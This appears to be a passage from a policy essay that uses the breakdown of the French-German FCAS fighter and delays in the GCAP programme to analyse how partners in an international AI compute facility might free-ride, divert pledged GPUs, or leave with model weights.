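Dassault and Airbus fell out over who would control the fighter, who would own the intellectual property and how they would divide the revenue, according to Antena 3's *Avionul european al viitorului e istorie*. It cites a German broadcaster's report that Dassault refused to give Airbus patents and sensitive information. Dassault wanted to be the principal manufacturer and said it had the expertise to build an entire fighter, while Airbus wanted a more balanced partnership.

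Dassault could bargain hard because it already builds the Rafale, which gave it a good outside option. The German defence minister, Boris Pistorius, has said that German industry couldn't manage a new fighter alone. Sharing its designs would also have meant Dassault helping to train a future competitor, and no amount of German money for the project would have removed that worry.

The governments also disagreed about what they needed. In February 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said that France needed an aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons and land on an aircraft carrier, but Germany currently didn't (Space Daily, *Airbus says will back two new European fighter jets 'if clients request'*, 2026). The French president's office replied that the partners' needs hadn't changed since the start. In June France and Germany gave up on the joint fighter, on the eve of the Berlin air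 show where the companies had agreed to work together eight years earlier (Aviation Week, *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce*, 2026).

Free-riding had little to do with the collapse of the FCAS fighter programme. Julien's *The Death of FCAS*, an opinion newsletter that accuses Germany and Airbus of planning the break, reports that the partners had committed about €3.4 billion and had no aircraft to test. Some Germans accused Dassault of trying to rewrite the agreement. That might have worked as hold-up if Germany had already paid for most of the aircraft, but the partners had committed only about 3% of the expected total, and Germany could still afford to leave. The drones and the data network may continue.

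### Late British money and a possible German partner in GCAP

Britain, Italy and Japan are developing a rival aircraft in the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), which they want in service by 2035. Edgewing, a joint venture of companies from the three countries, received a £4.6 billion contract in July 2026. *UK, Italy And Japan Seal £4.6 Billion Contract With Edgewing* (Indian Defense News, 2026) says that budget constraints delayed the contract by nine months and that British delays in funding had frustrated Japan. An earlier contract of £686 million kept the work going from April. *UK defense plan to unlock fresh GCAP contract before Farnborough Airshow* (Kington, 2026) reports that Britain came up with the money on the day the programme's cash was due to run out.

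Britain has now promised £8.6 billion over four years, so this was late payment rather than free-riding. But Italy and Japan still had to wait for a decision they couldn't control. The new contract runs for only 18 months, according to Airforce Technology's *Edgewing secures £4.6bn deal for next stage of GCAP fighter project* (2026), so the three governments will need another one around early 2028. The partners have settled the aircraft's requirements. However, an expert told the UK Parliament that countries in earlier projects had reopened contracts by asking for changes, and that competing companies had found it hard to agree on intellectual property.

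Germany may join GCAP. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered Merz joint development in October, and Euronews' *Airbus eyes UK-Japan-Italy fighter jet deal after rival collapse* (2026) reports that Airbus is interested. In November Pistorius expected a decision by the end of March 2027. Airbus could instead develop an aircraft with other European partners for the early 2040s, according to finanzen.at's *Pistorius will bis März Entscheidung über Kampfjet-Kooperation* (2026).

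Germany would join after the founders had paid for the riskiest early work, so they could ask for an entry fee to cover part of that cost. If Germany became an equal fourth partner, each founder's share of the bill would fall from a third to a quarter. But if the total cost rose with the square root of the number of partners, each founder would save only 13%, while its firms would lose a quarter of their share of the work. Britain's finance ministry might welcome that trade more than its aircraft industry would. Japan might be the hardest to persuade, because it badly wants the aircraft by 2035. Pistorius has said that Germany must check whether its entry would cause a delay that the others could hardly accept.

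## Does free-riding work differently when the contribution is compute?

British funding for the GCAP fighter arrived nine months late and still bought much the same work. A similar delay would harm a compute facility more, because the performance of leading AI clusters doubled about every nine months between 2019 and 2025. Pledged processors also have other buyers, and a partner that leaves may be able to take a copy of the finished model. These differences make free-riding easier in some ways, but they also make joining less risky.

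| | Joint aircraft or fusion reactor | AI compute facility |
|---|---|---|
| What partners contribute | Money, orders and components | Money, GPU-hours, sites, data and staff |
| How easily others can measure it | Parts are easy to count, but their true cost is hard to check | Hours are easy to meter, but unlike chips are hard to compare |
| Whether a partner can divert it | Rarely, because a reactor section has no other buyer | Within hours, to national or commercial work |
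| How fast it ages | Over decades | Over a few years |
| Whether a leaver can copy the output | It can copy data but needs factories to use them | It can copy the model weights and run them on any suitable chips |
| What leaving costs | Past spending, contracts and skilled jobs | Later models, support and votes, though it keeps machines at home |

### How a pledge shrinks

Suppose a partner pledges a cluster with 10% of the performance of the world's leading one. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of leading clusters grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. If that continues and the partner keeps supplying the same machines, its contribution will fall to 4% of the leading cluster's performance after one year and 1.6% after two, even though it has kept its pledge.

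More chips and better chips contributed about equally to that growth, at 1.6-fold a year each. The hardware cost of leading clusters rose 1.9-fold a year. A partner that renews its machines therefore falls behind more slowly, but it still falls behind:

| What the partner keeps constant | At the start | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same machines | 10% | 4% | 1.6% |
| The same budget, spent on a new cluster each year | 10% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
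| The same number of chips, always the newest | 10% | 6.4% | 4.1% |

Newer figures point to growth at least as fast. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, with simulations ranging from 2.3 to 5.1. At 3.3-fold, the same machines' share would fall from 10% to 3% in one year and 0.9% in two. The estimate covers whole sites, which don't necessarily work on one training run. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

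The largest sites also grow in jumps. Epoch AI expects no site to be much larger than SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, until the second half of 2027. A pledge of 110,000 H100-equivalents made in July 2026 would therefore stay near 10% of the largest site's capacity for over a year, then drop to about 3% by January 2028 if Meta's Hyperion site opens on schedule.

Ageing hardware may not matter to a laboratory that tests medical software, since its machines do as much work as they did before. It matters most when the partners want to stay near the frontier, and it leads to free-riding when only some of them keep up. Suppose A and B each start with 10 units of compute and half the votes. If A expands 2.5-fold a year and B changes nothing, after two years A supplies 62.5 units and B supplies 10, or 14% of the total. B still has half the votes unless the agreement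 requires them to be recalculated.

The partners could pledge a percentage of a leading cluster instead of a set number of machines, but their costs would rise quickly. If a tenth of a leading cluster costs €100 million this year, at the historical growth rate a tenth would cost €190 million next year and €361 million the year after. The American bill for ITER took almost 20 years to grow about sixfold, while a partner's bill under this arrangement would grow that much in under three. Its parliament might well refuse to pay, and it would be hard to call that refusal free-riding.

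### Old chips and rising rents

Estimates of how long AI chips stay useful vary a lot. Fortune (2026) reports that Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spread the chips' cost over five or six years in their accounts, and quotes a critic who thinks the chips' real lives are much shorter. *Lifespan of AI Chips*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), puts their useful life at one to three years.

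Rental prices in 2026 don't fit the shortest estimates of how long AI chips keep their value. A one-year contract for an H100, a chip released in 2022, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Some customers renewed at the price they had agreed two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis also arranges rentals, so it benefits from a busy market. But Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites separate data showing that even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year.

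The very oldest chips have done worse. Their median advertised price fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour between October 2024 and November 2026, while the newest group's rose from $2.12 to $5.45, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. The mix of listings changed over that time, so these are rough trends. The shortage may be ending, since The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden oversupply.

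Optimists argue that older chips will remain useful for running models. An investment research firm cited by Fortune (2025) notes that better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was originally. However, Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. This suggests that new chips have an even bigger advantage at running agents than their speed ratings imply.

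A compute pledge can therefore become more expensive to keep even as it shrinks relative to the frontier. A partner that supplied ten million H100-hours a year gave up $17 million in annual rent at the October 2025 price and $23.5 million at the March 2026 price. At the 2.5-fold annual growth rate, the same contribution shrank by about a third relative to the leading clusters over those five months.

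### Switching pledged processors to other work

A computing centre can stop a job, save its progress and give the processors to another user on the same day. Suppose a partner gets benefits worth $2 from each GPU-hour it contributes. If the rental price is $1.70, it does better by keeping its pledge. If the price rises to $2.35, it gains 35 cents per GPU-hour by breaking the pledge and renting the processors out, or $3.5 million on ten million GPU-hours. A government might also divert the processors to a national project, such as a model for its army, whatever the rental price.

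Governments usually cut aircraft orders when their own budgets are tight, which needn't happen to all of them in the same year. A chip shortage, however, tempts every partner to withhold compute at once, when replacements are hardest to buy. When SemiAnalysis looked for just 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half of the providers it asked had none left. CERN's computing grid is only limited evidence that partners would keep contributing during a shortage, since many of the processors CERN's partners supplied were too old to interest other buyers. A shortage might also make the facility's own output more valuable, which would offset some of the temptation.

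A country with idle machines would rather contribute compute hours than cash. If partners can choose each year which to contribute, they will offer cash when compute is scarce and hours when it is plentiful, which is the reverse of what the facility needs. The agreement should therefore fix the mix in advance.

It could also charge a partner the current rental price for every missing hour. That removes the profit from renting the chips to someone else, provided the partners agree on which price to use. In mid-October 2026, an H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026).

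When there is no compute to buy, the facility needs processor hours more than money. A partner could make up missed hours later, but at the 2.5-fold annual growth rate, it would have to provide 2.5 hours for each hour missed a year earlier to give its contribution its original weight. It would be simpler to let the facility's own software allocate the pledged processors. A partner could still withdraw them, but it would have to do so openly.

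### Cheaper entry and weaker hold-up

The same flexibility makes it easier to join, because a government can connect machines its universities already use and take them back if the project fails. By contrast, a company that has built special tools for one fighter jet can't do much else with them.

Flexible machines also protect a partner against hold-up. In the earlier example, B paid 300 for machines in A's country and expected computing time worth 450, but A demanded better terms and B ended up with only 150. Suppose B had instead kept its machines at home and could rent them out for 240 if the partnership broke down, while A would get nothing. Cooperation would then add 210 to what they could get separately. If they split that equally, B would get 345, which is 45 more than it paid. B would still get less than the 450 it expected, but it would no longer make a loss, so it would be willing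 to invest. B comes out ahead here if it can recover more than half of its 300 by renting, which is less likely in a glut.

But the protection goes to whoever controls the machines. If they are in A's country, A can shut B out and rent them to other customers. If A could get 240 that way, instead of the 150 that the extra capacity was worth to it before, B would end up with 105 instead of 150. A country hosting an unfinished fusion reactor has no such alternative, so hold-up by the host may be a bigger danger with compute.

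### Leaving with the model weights

A partner that leaves an AI facility with the model weights can make as many copies as it likes, whereas a partner that leaves an aircraft programme may keep the aircraft it bought but can't copy them. Abecassis and colleagues let the founders decide whether to license the models, publish them or have a central body run them. If a central body keeps the weights, a partner that leaves can't take them with it.

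Suppose the facility produces a new model every year, worth 100 to each partner in its first year and 50 in its second. A partner that couldn't keep last year's model would pay up to 100 for the new one, but a partner with a copy would pay only up to 50. If models lost just 20% of their value in a year, the partner with a copy would pay no more than 20. Fast progress therefore reduces the gain from leaving with a copy. Open-weight models may also catch up with the copy within months, ending any advantage it gives.

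The partner would then need enough chips to run the model. A few hundred might be enough for a ministry, but a service for the whole country would need many more. The partner would have to fix security flaws itself and would get no help when somebody found a way round the model's safeguards. It would also lose its influence over future models. Uppsala University (2026) argues that access to frontier models doesn't protect a country from their risks, and that protection requires a say in how developers train and oversee the models and how fast they proceed.

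However, the partner's engineers would take home know-how as well as the weights, and nobody could take that knowledge back. Abecassis and colleagues point out that frontier developers rely mainly on trade secrets rather than patents. A few experienced engineers who know which experiments failed could save their country a lot of money.

The remaining partners might also disagree about whether to deny later models to the partner that left. Abecassis and colleagues expect members' differing interests to make it hard to withhold models from other countries, which they consider an advantage because more people would benefit. The same difficulty would make it harder for partners to punish free-riding.

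Keeping the only copy of the model weights at a guarded site would give partners more to lose by leaving, but it would also increase the host's power. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* lists two aims that are hard to combine here: making the weights easier to secure and preventing any single country from ending up in control of superintelligence. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Partners could encrypt a second copy of the weights and divide the key among several of them, so that no one country could use it alone.

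### Buildings and power lines

The difference from aircraft and reactors may be small, because compute also depends on buildings, power lines and large chip orders, which tie up money for years. Amazon's New Carlisle campus in Indiana, for a time the largest known AI data centre, has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity and cost about $35 billion, according to Epoch AI. Governments that spend that much will expect work for their own companies.

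The objection is right about the site, but most of the money goes to short-lived equipment. Suppose a campus spends €1 billion on buildings and power that last 20 years, and €2 billion on chips that it replaces every four years. The buildings and power are a third of the initial cost but an eleventh of the total over 20 years. Construction is also faster than for fusion projects, since companies can build even gigawatt-scale data centres in two years or less (Epoch AI (2025)).

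Chip orders commit partners less firmly than aircraft contracts do, because other users can take the chips. A partner left with a half-finished reactor section, by contrast, would recover only the value of the steel. SemiAnalysis reports that AI companies often sign rental contracts for four or five years, and that some customers sublet part of what they rent. If a partner has agreed to pay $3 an hour and the market price falls to $2, it can recover two-thirds of its payments by subletting.

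Workshare would also be less effective at keeping partners in a compute facility, because much of the money would be spent on GPUs from the United States, which might not be a member. Partners could instead divide the construction contracts, research posts and sites. Sites are the most visible of these benefits, but splitting a 100,000-chip cluster across five sites so that each partner could host one would slow large training runs. Joint aircraft programmes have similarly lost efficiency by dividing work among partners.

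### How the three designs compare

A single campus is the most similar to ITER. Partners contribute mostly cash, so they have no processors to divert and would most likely free-ride by paying late or refusing to help replace the chips. The host, however, can divert everyone's machines. Partners should agree on how to fund the second generation of chips before they build the first, and should give the facility, not the host government, control over who uses the chips.

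Linking national machines makes entry cheapest and free-riding easiest. A partner can let its machines age or switch them to other work, and it may still have a copy of the weights. Uppsala University favours this kind of partnership, with training distributed among the members, but one country could then stall a training run for every member by withdrawing its processors. The design is safer for many separate experiments or tests, where a missing partner only slows the work. Partners should pledge a minimum performance that rises every year, and recalculate votes based on what each has supplied.

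Partners that rent compute have no machines of their own to divert, and short contracts let them move to newer chips. But a fixed pledge of $100 million would have bought about 59 million H100-hours at the October 2025 price and only 43 million at the March 2026 price. A long contract would fix the price, but if one partner stopped paying, the others would have to cover its payments. They could use or sublet its hours, and would lose money mainly if rents had fallen since they signed. Renting is therefore a sensible start for countries that don't yet trust each other, provided they can find a supplier they trust.
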